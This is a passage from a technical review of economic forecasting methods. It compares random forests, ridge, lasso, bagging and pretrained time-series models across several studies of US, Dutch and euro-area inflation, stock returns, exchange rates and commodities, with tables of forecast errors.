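- *The loss function* was best left alone. Replacing squared error with one that ignores small errors usually made forecasts worse.

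The comparison of shrinkage with factors is unusually thorough, with 18 alternatives to the factor model. Ridge, the lasso and a mixture of the two are each applied to the original series, to all their principal components, and to the components of the series and their lags together, and each combination is tuned in two ways. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues recommend reducing the data to a few factors and then fitting a nonlinear model to them.

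This seems to contradict Medeiros and colleagues, whose ridge forecasts had an average RMSE 9% below that of the factor model. The choice of target explains part of the difference. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues average over five series, and inflation is one of the two for which replacing factors with other kinds of shrinkage did the least harm. Medeiros and colleagues also found that ridge relied mainly on past inflation, individual price series and employment, whereas a few factors blend the price series with all the other predictors. Choosing the factors with inflation in mind lowered their average relative RMSE only from 0.835 to about 0.83.

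Nonlinear models may improve inflation forecasts without many predictors. At horizons of 3, 9 and 12 months, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' best inflation forecasts came from kernel ridge regression using only past inflation. This method applies ridge to a very large set of nonlinear transformations of the predictors. Random forests also significantly beat a linear autoregression at these horizons, whether they used past inflation alone or added over a hundred other series. In Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' plots of twelve-month errors over time, nonlinearity and extra data clearly helped for every target except inflation.

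### A neural network with little to add

*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* finds much less benefit from nonlinearity. It forecasts the monthly change in US unemployment from 130 predictors using small neural networks, which pass weighted sums of the predictors through simple nonlinear functions, with a ridge penalty to shrink the weights. Replacing these functions with linear ones gives a shrunken linear model, which makes the two easy to compare.

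The table gives the change in average absolute error for 2000 to 2024, relative to a forecast that always uses the past median.

| Amount of shrinkage | Neural network | Linear version |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly heavy | −6% | −7% |
| None | +50% | +13% |

With fairly heavy shrinkage, the linear version was slightly better than the network, though their forecasts looked nearly identical. Without shrinkage, both did worse than the past median, and the network did much worse. The two models' forecasts were also nearly identical for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production.

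The one-month result agrees with Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, who found the smallest nonlinear gains at short horizons. The one-year result is harder to reconcile with theirs. The two studies use different nonlinear models and measures of error, so one kind of nonlinearity may work where another fails. The neural-network study covers neither forests nor inflation, so it offers only indirect evidence about the forest's lead in forecasting inflation. It offers much stronger evidence for shrinkage, because flexible models can fit more noise.

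### Does the lead depend on the benchmark?

In Medeiros and colleagues' study, the random forest's average RMSE is 26% below the random walk's. Most of this gap reflects the weakness of the random walk, which forecasts a single month's inflation from the latest month's noisy rate. If inflation rates in different months are uncorrelated, a constant forecast equal to average inflation has half the random walk's MSE, and so an RMSE about 29% lower.

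Monthly inflation from 1990 to 2015 comes close to this case. Medeiros and colleagues' summary statistics imply that rates 2 to 36 months apart had an average correlation of about 0.01. The forest's RMSE relative to the random walk averaged 0.72 for single months 2 to 12 months ahead. By this rough calculation, someone who knew the period's average inflation in advance could have matched the forest without any predictors. No forecaster knew that average in 1990, when the previous 30 years included the high inflation of the 1970s, so getting the level about right counts in the forest's favor. But the comparison with the random walk greatly overstates how much the predictors contributed to its accuracy.

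The forest's lead is smaller against better benchmarks. For single months, its RMSE was about 8% below the autoregression's and 9% below the trend-and-noise model's. The random walk is much harder to beat for the twelve-month total, and both the autoregression and the factor model failed to do so. The forest's RMSE for that total was 23% below the random walk's and 16% below the trend-and-noise model's.

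### Does it depend on the period?

Medeiros and colleagues also report results for two parts of the sample. Monthly inflation was almost twice as volatile in the second part as in the first. The table gives average relative RMSEs over the 13 horizons, again with the random walk as the benchmark.

| Forecast | 1990–2000 | 2001–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.793 | 0.728 |
| Ridge | 0.826 | 0.751 |
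| Complete subset regression | 0.849 | 0.813 |
| Autoregression | 0.871 | 0.828 |
| Lasso | 0.879 | 0.762 |
| Bagged linear regression | 0.907 | 0.775 |
| Factor model | 0.970 | 0.810 |

The forest ranked first and ridge second in both periods, with the forest ahead by 3% to 4% each time. The other rankings were less stable. Bagged regression was 4% worse than the autoregression in the first period and 6% better in the second. The lasso went from slightly worse than the autoregression to 8% better.

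Consumer prices fell by 1.8% in November 2008, and that month alone accounts for about a fifth of the squared variation in monthly inflation from 2001 to 2015. One lucky forecast could therefore lower a method's RMSE a lot. But the forest also had the lowest mean absolute error, which gives large errors less weight, at 11 of the 13 horizons over the full sample. Over rolling four-year periods, its RMSE was lower than those of the three univariate benchmarks at least 68% of the time at every horizon. The forest's lead up to 2015 thus does not seem to come from one episode.

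Later tests are less favourable. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) forecasts quarterly US inflation with forests and with boosted trees. Boosting grows small trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds only a fraction of each tree's prediction to the forecast. The paper's method, also called LGB+, fits a one-predictor linear regression alongside the tree at each step and keeps whichever predicts held-out data better.

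Linear steps are added because trees approximate straight lines inefficiently. If a predictor is evenly spread over its range, a tree with four equal groups captures 94% of the variation in a straight-line effect, but it must estimate three cut-offs and four averages, while a regression estimates only a slope and an intercept. This inefficiency matters in short samples, especially for series that depend mainly on their own past.

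The table gives RMSEs relative to an autoregression for mid-2007 to 2019. The last row is for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' forecasts.

| Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Boosted trees | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| LGB+ | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Professional forecasters | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

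The forest beat the autoregression at all three horizons, by 4% to 17%, while boosted trees beat the autoregression only at the longest. Adding linear steps to boosting (LGB+) helped a lot at one and two quarters, but LGB+ beat the forest only at one quarter. The professional forecasters beat all three methods at every horizon, perhaps because they knew about recent events that were not yet in the data.

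The evaluation covers only 51 quarters, so differences of a few per cent could easily be due to chance. The forest's lead over the autoregression also disappeared after 2020.

### Unequal weights for the trees

An ordinary forest gives every tree the same weight, although some trees forecast better than others. Beck and Wolf (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, estimate the weights instead. Let μ be the list of the trees' average errors and Σ the matrix of the variances and covariances of their errors. The hedged forest chooses weights w to minimise

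(w′μ)² + w′Σw

The first term is the squared bias of the weighted forecast and the second is its variance. The weights must add up to 1, but some can be negative. If two trees tend to make the same errors and one makes larger ones, subtracting part of the worse tree's forecast cancels some of the shared error. Beck and Wolf prevent extreme weights by requiring the weights' absolute values to add up to no more than 2.

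Estimating the weights again means estimating too many coefficients from too few observations. With 500 trees, Σ contains over 125,000 different variances and covariances, but the training sample has fewer than 360 months. Beck and Wolf therefore shrink their estimate of Σ, and they also give recent errors more weight. Under the usual formula for such weights, their setting places more than half the weight on the last five months.

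The hedged and ordinary random forests forecast annual inflation in the United States and Switzerland 1 to 12 months ahead, from 1990 to 2023, using 464 predictors including lags. The hedged forest's RMSE, averaged over the horizons, was 2.8% to 7.0% lower than the ordinary forest's across the six price indices. The improvement was largest for Swiss prices excluding food and energy. For the main US consumer price index, it was 3.1%, with no gain one month ahead.

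Most of this improvement seems to come from emphasizing recent errors. Beck and Wolf also estimated the weights with methods that are designed for data without a time pattern and treat all past months equally. The table gives RMSEs relative to the ordinary forest, averaged over the 12 horizons.

| Price index | Recent errors count more | All months count equally |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer prices | 0.965 | 0.976 |
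| US consumer prices, excluding food and energy | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| US consumption deflator | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| US consumption deflator, excluding food and energy | 0.976 | 1.005 |
| Swiss consumer prices | 0.978 | 1.013 |
| Swiss consumer prices, excluding food and energy | 0.938 | 0.980 |

The hedged forest's average gain over the six indices is 3.6% when recent errors get more weight and 0.9% when they don't. Most of this gain therefore comes from adapting to change, the other source of improvement that Stock and Watson suggested. Beck and Wolf also find that the gains were largest after recessions, when relationships among economic series are more likely to have shifted.

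The study compares its method only with an ordinary random forest. A 3% to 7% improvement on the ordinary forest would roughly double that forest's earlier lead over ridge, if that lead still held. It would not be enough to beat an autoregression in a period when the ordinary forest does 15% or 20% worse than the autoregression.

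## Forecasts through the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

US consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9% during 2021, after almost four decades of mostly low and stable inflation. *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025) reports an even sharper change in the Netherlands, where inflation rose from around 2% to a peak of 17.1% in September 2022. Economists had tuned and tested most forecasting methods on data from the stable decades before the surge. The bias that bagging and shrinkage add can cause large forecast errors when inflation moves far from its past average.

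### How averaging and shrinkage hold a forecast down

A random forest averages past outcomes, so it cannot forecast inflation above the highest rate in its sample. This ceiling mattered little for US forecasters whose data began in 1960, because inflation averaged over 12% in 1979. The weights in the average were probably a bigger obstacle. A past month gets a large weight if many trees put it in the same final group as the current month. Suppose inflation averaged 2% in calm months and 10% in high-inflation months. A forecast of 7% then requires 62.5% of the weight to fall on the high-inflation months. At the end of 2020, inflation and interest rates were both low, so most trees would have grouped the current month with other calm months.

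A forest can instead forecast the change in inflation and add it to the current rate. That removes the ceiling on the level, but the forest still cannot forecast a jump bigger than the largest in its sample.

Ridge and lasso forecasts have no upper limit because they are linear in the predictors. But shrinking the coefficients also shrinks the response to extreme values. In the earlier example with fifty weak predictors, the predictors' combined contribution to the target has a standard deviation of 0.5σ. Halving every coefficient halves that contribution in the forecast, which adds little error in an ordinary month and a lot in an extreme one. The table gives the MSE that each method adds to the unavoidable σ², in units of σ², if the predictors are normally distributed.

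| Distance of the combined contribution from its mean | OLS | Every coefficient halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.33 | 1.08 |

OLS is better beyond about 1.8 standard deviations, a range that includes about 8% of months. Halving is still better on average, but its largest errors come when the predictors point to unusually high or low inflation.

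If a predictor barely moved in the past, the data contain little information about its effect. Its t statistic therefore tends to be small, and both the lasso and bagging shrink its coefficient heavily. If the predictor then moves a lot, the forecast hardly responds.

### Forecasts from December 2020

*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines what a forecaster could have predicted for 2021 with the data available that January. It fits five machine-learning models to FRED-MD: ridge, the lasso, the elastic net, a random forest and a neural network. Their predictors are about 128 monthly series and eight principal components, with four lags of each. The paper chooses the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation that respects the order of the data, and it makes a separate direct forecast for each month of 2021.

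The main benchmark is an ARMA model, which forecasts inflation from its previous value and the previous forecast error. Another univariate model switches between a low-inflation and a high-inflation state, and a third has coefficients that can drift from January 2020 onwards. The table gives the average forecast for 2021 and the RMSE of the twelve monthly forecasts, both in annualised percentage points.

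| Forecast | Average for 2021 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five machine-learning models | 3.00 | 4.9 |
| ARMA, estimated on 1960–2020 | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Switching model | 3.29 | 4.6 |
| Drifting coefficients | 1.73 | 6.0 |
| ARMA, estimated on 1973–1980 | 6.19 | 2.4 |
| Actual inflation | 6.93 | – |

The machine-learning average had an RMSE about 14% higher than the ARMA model's, despite using over a hundred more series. Its forecasts also fell during the year, from 4.65% for January to 2.07% for December, while actual inflation rose to 8.26%.

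The table gives the error for the average of the five models' forecasts, so it doesn't show whether ridge did better than the forest. Averaging forecasts never produces a larger error than the average error of the individual forecasts, so the models' average error was at least 4.9.

Stevanović found a similar pattern in eight more US price indices, all of which rose faster than the ARMA and machine-learning models forecast. For seven of the eight, the machine-learning average was further below the outcome than the ARMA forecast was. The exception was consumer prices excluding food and energy, which rose 5.34%, compared with forecasts of 2.63% from the machine-learning average and 2.18% from the ARMA model.

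Shrinkage cannot be the main cause of these errors, because the ARMA model, which uses none, has an error of 3.4 percentage points for 2021. The machine-learning average has an error of 3.9 points, only 0.5 points larger, so the machine-learning methods account for at most a small part of it.

### The estimation sample mattered more than the method

Stevanović blames the estimation sample. When a sample mixes calm and inflationary periods, the estimated intercept is roughly a weighted average of the intercepts for the two:

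estimated intercept ≈ (share of calm months) × (calm intercept) + (share of inflationary months) × (inflationary intercept)

The years 1973 to 1980 make up only 13% of the months from 1960 to 2020, so the calm years dominate the full-sample estimates. The full-sample ARMA coefficients imply that inflation eventually returns to about 3.5%, whereas the coefficients estimated on 1973–1980 alone imply a return to about 8.3%. With the 1973–1980 coefficients, the same model started from the same month therefore forecasts 6.19% for 2021 instead of 3.52%.

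Another version keeps the full-sample ARMA model and adds the errors that a similar model made in 1978. Its average forecast of 6.83% is almost exactly right, partly because large monthly errors in opposite directions happen to cancel. Its RMSE of 3.3 is well above the 2.4 of the model estimated on 1970s data.

These corrections depend on choosing the right historical comparison, which is much easier with hindsight. Stevanović argues that the signs were visible in December 2020, when an index of supply-chain pressure was four standard deviations above its average and monetary policy was loose. The study tests how much the choice matters in three ways:

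- *Other estimation windows.* Of 56 windows that start between 1970 and 1977 and end between 1978 and 1984, 34 give an average forecast between 5.5% and 8.5%.
- *Other past errors.* Adding the errors from starting dates between late 1977 and early 1979 gives 6% to 8%, but dates in 1974 and 1975 give negative forecasts for 2021. Averaging over all starting dates from 1973 to 1980 gives 5.0%.
- *Another surge.* For 1979, the ordinary ARMA model forecasts 8.0% and one estimated on 1973–1975 forecasts 9.1%, compared with an actual 12.5%. Adding the errors from 1973 gives 12.9%.

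Re-estimating on an earlier surge closed most of the gap in 2021 but only about a quarter of it in 1979. Both tests cover years when inflation did surge, so they don't measure the error from predicting a surge that never comes. Suppose inflation in 2021 could only have been 2% or 6.93%. A forecast of 6.19% would then have had a lower expected squared error than the machine-learning forecast of 3.00% only if the chance of a surge was above 53%. Few forecasters thought a surge was that likely at the time. In the first quarter of 2021, the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was about 2.5%.

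### Updating the forecasts as inflation rose

A forecaster who re-estimates a model every month can learn from the first high inflation readings. In Stevanović's data, the machine-learning forecasts for one or two months ahead started to rise in May 2021. Longer-horizon forecasts still showed inflation returning quickly to its pre-pandemic level.

Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, reran the comparison by Medeiros and colleagues, in which the random forest had the lowest errors for US inflation up to 2015. They reproduced the main results, then extended the data to October 2022. The forest's forecasts for 2020 to 2022 were "disappointing", while some boosting methods and a model with changing volatility were more accurate. Even outside the surge, other methods often beat the forest once Naghi and colleagues added more competitors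 and data for Canada and the United Kingdom.

Boosted trees and forests both predict with averages of past data. One possible reason for boosted trees to do better is that they add up many small corrections, so their forecast can exceed every outcome in the sample. A forest's forecast is an average of past outcomes, so it can't exceed the highest one.

A neural network designed to follow a changing trend did reasonably well. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π\**, models trend inflation as a slow-moving function of 122 FRED-MD series and re-estimates it every month from December 2020 to November 2023. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of a random walk and the trend-and-noise model, but only about as accurate as those of an autoregression. In early 2021, one version predicted inflation close to 4% over the next year, while professional forecasters predicted 2.2% and actual inflation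 was 7.3%. The professionals predicted the fall in inflation earlier than the model did.

Shrinkage did better on Dutch data. Berben and colleagues forecast inflation over 2010 to 2023 from 129 series, re-estimating their models on the most recent 18 years of data. Their main benchmark was a random walk in monthly price changes, with a small average drift. Ridge was the most accurate machine-learning method overall, and random forests did not consistently beat linear models. None of the machine-learning methods consistently beat the Dutch central bank's official forecasts.

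Berben and colleagues produced their best forecasts by forecasting monthly price changes and adding them up to get annual inflation, which probably helped during the surge. Six months ahead, half of the price changes that make up the annual rate have already happened, and these enter the forecast without shrinkage. A model that forecasts the annual rate directly has to estimate how much of the recent rise will remain in it.

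### Simple forecasts in the United States and the euro area

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, compare methods that forecast annual inflation using about 20 monthly series. The forecasts start in 1986 for the United States and 2010 for the euro area, and run to April 2025 with an expanding estimation window. The ARIMA model is an autoregression for changes in annual inflation. The Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) forecasts all the series together and shrinks its coefficients towards a simple prior model. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points.

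| Forecast | US, 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Euro area, 1 month | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.362 | 0.849 | 1.254 | 1.873 | 0.334 | 0.760 |
| No change | 0.398 | 0.865 | 1.265 | 1.864 | 0.360 | 0.813 |
| Factor model | 0.364 | 0.856 | 1.266 | 1.911 | 0.342 | 0.791 |
| BVAR | 0.486 | 0.935 | 1.318 | 1.931 | 0.426 | 1.039 |
| Random forest | 0.590 | 0.924 | 1.173 | 1.341 | 1.295 | 1.492 |

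At one and three months, the ARIMA model has the lowest error in both regions, and the no-change forecast's error is always close to it. At one year in the euro area, the BVAR has an RMSE of 3.08, compared with 2.39 for ARIMA and 2.43 for no change.

The forest does much better at longer horizons for the US. Twelve months ahead, its RMSE is 28% below the no-change forecast's. Grob and colleagues attribute this gain to the forest's use of longer lags of inflation. The result does not contradict Naghi and colleagues, because the US errors cover almost 40 years and the surge is a small part of that period.

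In the euro area, the forest's one-month RMSE is nearly four times that of the ARIMA model, compared with 1.6 times in the United States. Much of the difference may arise because a forest cannot forecast inflation above the highest rate in its training data. The euro-area data begin in 2001 and contain no high inflation before the surge, whereas the US data include the 1970s. The shorter euro-area sample also provides less training data.

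The study mainly examines whether forecasters' stated ranges were wide enough. The BVAR's ranges were too narrow, and evidence of this in the euro area grew very quickly during 2021 and 2022. The factor model's one-month ranges were about right until late 2022, when they also became too narrow. These methods therefore missed the surge and understated how large their errors might be.

### One shrinkage method in three periods

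Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, report results for 1990–2019, 2020–2021 and 2022–2025 separately. Their method repeats a ridge regression and changes the penalty each time. In each round it minimises

(average squared error) + λ Σ βⱼ²/β̃ⱼ²

where β̃ⱼ is the estimate from the previous round. A small coefficient gets a heavier penalty in the next round, becomes smaller still, and ends at zero. Large coefficients are hardly affected.

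With uncorrelated predictors, this gives another shrinkage function, whose weight is zero if |t| is below a threshold c and [1 + √(1 − c²/t²)]/2 otherwise. For c = 1.96, the weights are 0.60 at t = 2, 0.88 at t = 3 and 0.94 at t = 4. The weight jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the threshold, so the rule lies between a pretest and the lasso.

Cubadda and colleagues forecast US consumer price inflation using FRED-MD data and rolling windows of 30 and later 41 years. The table gives RMSEs relative to an autoregression with one lag.

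| Period | Forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 | Broken adaptive ridge | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| | Lasso | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 2020–2021 | Broken adaptive ridge | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| | Lasso | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 2022–2025 | Broken adaptive ridge | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| | Lasso | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

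Before the pandemic, broken adaptive ridge was clearly the best method one month ahead. In 2020 and 2021 it did worse than the autoregression at every horizon except twelve months. From 2022 to 2025, when monthly re-estimation could take account of the surge, shrinkage again improved one-month forecasts, though broken adaptive ridge gained less than before the pandemic and the lasso did about as well.

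The ranking for 2020 and 2021 is unreliable because it depends on 24 months, a few of them extreme. One version of the adaptive lasso had a one-month RMSE 29% higher than the autoregression's but a mean absolute error 7% lower. This can happen only if a few very large errors outweigh many small gains in the RMSE.

At longer horizons, the methods often have the same relative RMSE to two decimals despite their different penalties, most likely because they all dropped nearly every predictor. If so, the ratios near 1 show that heavy shrinkage keeps forecasts from being much less accurate than an autoregression's, but they are not evidence that the other series contained no useful information.

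### First-published and revised data

Statistical agencies revise many series after first publishing them. Estimates of employment and industrial production can change substantially as late survey returns arrive, and agencies also update their seasonal adjustments. Stevanović's forecasts use the January 2021 vintage of FRED-MD, which is the data as it stood at that date, so they do not reflect later revisions.

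Most comparisons instead use a single recent data vintage. Cubadda and colleagues use the June 2026 vintage even for forecasts dated 1990, and Grob and colleagues use one from 2025. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review with its own forecasting exercise, also uses revised data and says so.

Testing forecasts on revised data probably favours methods with many predictors over univariate benchmarks. Suppose a predictor's final value has variance 1, and its first published value adds unrelated noise with variance 0.25. With the first value, the predictor's best coefficient and the share of the target's variance it explains are both 1/1.25, or 80%, of what they are with the final value. An autoregression for consumer prices avoids most of this loss because price indices change little after publication. Comparisons between ridge and the lasso should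 change less, since both use the same noisy predictors.

Berben and colleagues accept that ignoring data revisions may make their machine-learning forecasts look too accurate, but they think this is very unlikely to change the ranking of methods much. They note that Dutch inflation is not revised and cite a 2003 study by Ben Bernanke and Jean Boivin in which the range of data mattered more than whether the data were revised. They could not test this directly because no large collection of data vintages exists for the Netherlands. Their exercise does allow for publication delays. In early March, for example, a forecaster may have only January's figures for many series.

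Data revisions are too small to explain the errors of 2021. The machine-learning models missed by almost four percentage points with the original data, and the random forest also did badly in later studies with other data. Revisions matter more when the differences between methods are small. A gain of 2% or 3% over an autoregression on revised data might disappear in real time.

Choosing a method after seeing the outcomes can matter more than using data that forecasters did not have at the time. In Stevanović's exercise, changing the estimation period raised the ARMA forecast for 2021 by 2.7 percentage points. A researcher who tried several estimation periods and reported only the best result would greatly overstate how accurate a forecaster could have been.

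### Pretrained models

A newer alternative is the pretrained time-series model, a large neural network that companies such as Google and Amazon train on huge collections of series from many fields. A forecaster gives the model a series' past values and gets a forecast without estimating a model on macroeconomic data. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, updated in August 2026, tested six of these models on FRED-MD. Only three were competitive with a simple autoregression. Those three were about as accurate as BVARs and factor models, or slightly less accurate, and occasionally produced unreasonable forecasts. The most accurate method was a hybrid in which a pretrained model forecasts the errors left by a BVAR.

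The pretrained models did relatively better after the pandemic began, but Carriero and colleagues warn that the models' training data include that period. Several models had also been trained on many of the FRED-MD series they were used to forecast. A model trained on data from the surge has an advantage that no forecaster had in 2020. *MACROCAST* (2026) addresses this by building a pretrained model from data vintages.

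Another solution is to test the models on newer data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares pretrained and classical models on 101 FRED-MD series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after most of the pretrained models' training data end. An automatically selected ARIMA model ranked first. For the months from November 2025, its average scaled absolute error was 0.72, compared with 0.86 for Google's TimesFM-3, which beat only the naive benchmarks. The result depends on a single forecast starting date, December 2024, and a period without an inflation surge.

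## Stock, commodity and exchange-rate forecasts

A good forecast of a market price tends to change the price, which rarely happens with inflation forecasts. If traders expect oil to be 10% more expensive next month, they buy and store it now, and today's price rises until the expected profit roughly covers storage, interest and risk. Trading therefore removes most patterns that are easy to find, and the rest may not last. *Let's Do It Again* (Hillebrand, Lee and Medeiros, 2012) quotes a warning that returns can become harder to predict because of "the forecaster's own efforts".

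This makes very simple benchmarks hard to beat. For exchange rates and commodities, the usual benchmark is a forecast that the price will not change. Shares earn more than safe assets on average, so their usual benchmark is the historical mean, which forecasts that next month's return will equal the average past return. Most studies forecast the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills.

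### What an R² of 1% is worth

For returns, the benchmark in the out-of-sample R² is the historical mean. A value of 1% lowers the RMSE by only half a per cent, but this can still matter to an investor. Hillebrand and colleagues use a formula from John Campbell and Samuel Thompson for someone who dislikes risk and puts more money into shares when the forecast is higher. The proportional increase in the investor's average excess return is

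[R²/(1−R²)] × [(1+S²)/S²]

where S is the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return on shares divided by its standard deviation. For monthly US data from 1871 to 2005, S² is 0.012. An R² of 1% then raises the average excess return by 85%. With a typical level of risk aversion, that is an increase from 4.8% to 8.9% a year. The investor also takes more risk to earn it, and after allowing for this the gain is worth about 2 percentage points a year.

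The example assumes that the investor knows the true coefficients, pays no trading costs and can borrow freely. In practice, estimation error can easily wipe out the gain. Suppose ten equally useful, uncorrelated predictors together explain 1% of the variance of returns, and the forecaster has 240 months of data. OLS would have an expected out-of-sample R² of about −3%. Shrinking the OLS coefficients by the best common weight, about 0.2, would raise this to 0.2%, a fifth of the R² that the true coefficients would give.

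A true R² of 1% is also hard to detect. By the rough formula used earlier for relative MSE, it is only about one standard error above zero after 31 years of monthly forecasts, and reaching two standard errors would take about 130 years.

### Bagging a sign restriction

Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch reported in 2008 that the usual predictors of the equity premium did not reliably beat the historical mean. In the same year, Campbell and Thompson found that many of them did if the forecaster ruled out implausible coefficients and forecasts. For example, a higher dividend yield should predict higher returns, so the forecaster sets a negative estimate of its coefficient to zero. The forecaster can also replace any negative forecast of the equity premium with zero.

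Both restrictions make the forecasting rule change abruptly, and bagging can smooth that change. If the OLS estimate equals t standard errors, bagging the sign restriction changes it to tΦ(t) + φ(t) standard errors. Estimates of −1, 0 and 1 become 0.08, 0.40 and 1.08. The table gives the expected squared error in units of σ²/T, mostly from calculations by Hillebrand and colleagues.

| True b | No predictor | OLS | Sign restriction | Bagged restriction |
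|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Bagging improves on the plain restriction if the predictor has a real effect in the expected direction, but does worse than it if the predictor is useless. With 120 months of data, a predictor that truly explains 1% of the variance has a b of about 1.1, within the range where bagging helps.

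Hillebrand and colleagues tested this on the monthly return of the S&P 500 share index over Treasury bills. They used 11 predictors, one at a time, with a rolling window of 120 months and 372 forecasts from 1975 to 2005. The table gives the out-of-sample R² in per cent for four of the predictors and for the average of all 11 forecasts.

| Predictor | No restriction | Positive forecast | Positive forecast, bagged | Both restrictions | Both, bagged |
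|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield | −2.62 | −0.82 | −0.17 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Earnings yield | −1.94 | −0.59 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Treasury bill rate | −4.77 | −0.96 | −0.77 | −0.45 | −0.73 |
| Inflation | −3.53 | −1.37 | −1.00 | −1.32 | −0.78 |
| Average of 11 forecasts | −0.53 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Without restrictions, all 11 predictors did worse than the historical mean. Bagging the positive-forecast restriction helped in all 11 cases, but only two of the resulting forecasts beat the historical mean. Bagging the sign restriction helped in only three cases, which suggests that most of the predictors were close to useless or that their effects changed over time.

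The best result, 0.87%, comes mainly from the restrictions and from averaging across predictors. Bagging adds only 0.04 percentage points. The 0.87% is only about one standard error above zero.

A positive R² did not guarantee a gain for the investor. By the simple version of the formula, R²/S², the dividend yield's R² of 0.16% should have raised the average excess return by 13%. But Hillebrand and colleagues found that the investor's actual results, adjusted for risk, were worse with this forecast than with the historical mean. The Treasury bill rate did better despite a negative R². With gains this small, the outcome depends heavily on whether the forecast was right in the few months with the largest returns.

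### Seventeen stock markets

In *Forecasting Market Returns* (2016, final version 2017), Jordan, Vivian and Wohar tested bagging in 17 markets, covering 11 in Asia and the G7 countries, with Japan in both groups. The data run from January 1995 to June 2011, and the forecasts start in 2003. For each market, they began with a regression on ten predictors, including dividend yields, interest rates and trading volume. They kept the predictors with t statistics above 1.645 in absolute value, and bagged this rule over 1,000 resamples.

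They also compared bagging with a simple average of ten forecasts, each based on one predictor. The table summarises their results for returns one month ahead, relative to the historical mean.

| Forecast | Median relative MSE | Markets where it beat the historical mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 1.062 | 4 |
| Simple average | 0.986 | 11 |
| Bagging, with limits | 0.982 | 13 |
| Simple average, with limits | 0.986 | 14 |

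The limits keep the forecast equity premium between zero and a ceiling that depends on the market's volatility, about 1 percentage point a month for the US. These limits match an investor who never bets against shares and never puts more than 150% of the portfolio into them. They lower bagging's median relative MSE from 1.062 to 0.982 but don't change the simple average's. So bagging must have produced many extreme forecasts, even though it is meant to reduce variance.

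With the limits, bagging was more accurate than the simple average in 13 of the 17 markets, though usually by a small margin. This is some of the best evidence for bagging in financial forecasting, but the forecasts cover only eight and a half years, and share prices in different countries often move together. The average correlation between monthly returns is about 0.7 within the G7 and slightly under 0.5 within the Asian group. Jordan and colleagues also applied the limits to their accuracy tests only after bagging had done poorly without them, although the limits themselves come from earlier work.

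Jordan and colleagues allowed for luck in trying many methods by generating 5,000 artificial data sets, applying every method to each, and recording the best result from each set. A method passed only if it beat nearly all of these best results. With the limits, bagging passed in most of the Asian markets on at least one measure. In the G7 it passed only for Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and only on a test that adjusts the MSE for the noise in estimated coefficients. That test checks whether the predictors contain any information, which is easier to establish than a lower forecast error.

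The estimated gains for investors are much larger than the gains in accuracy. In Taiwan, bagging without limits had an MSE 7% higher than the historical mean's, but an investor who followed it while keeping their shareholding between 0% and 150% would have gained the equivalent of 15.6 percentage points a year. In Singapore the gain was 18.7 points. The period includes the crash of 2008, so holding few shares for several months could account for much of these gains. In the United States the gain was 3.3 points and not statistically significant, and in Canada there was a loss.

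### The S&P 500, exchange rates and commodities

The evidence for shrinkage is weaker in quarterly US data. Stock and Watson found that, in forecasts of S&P 500 growth one quarter ahead, the shrinkage methods had RMSEs of 1.019 to 1.033 relative to DFM-5, the five-factor model. An autoregression with four lags, which uses only the index's own past, had a relative RMSE of 1.006. The shrinkage methods therefore had RMSEs 1% to 3% higher than the autoregression.

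Their data also contain five exchange-rate series and five share-price series. The table gives median RMSEs relative to DFM-5 over 1985 to 2008.

| Series | Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | AR(4) | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.974 |
| | OLS on all fifty | 1.105 | 1.087 | 1.072 |
| | Bagging | 1.002 | 1.020 | 1.043 |
| | BMA | 1.003 | 1.009 | 1.018 |
| Share prices | AR(4) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.967 |
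| | OLS on all fifty | 1.049 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| | Bagging | 1.010 | 0.979 | 0.967 |
| | BMA | 1.001 | 0.980 | 0.958 |

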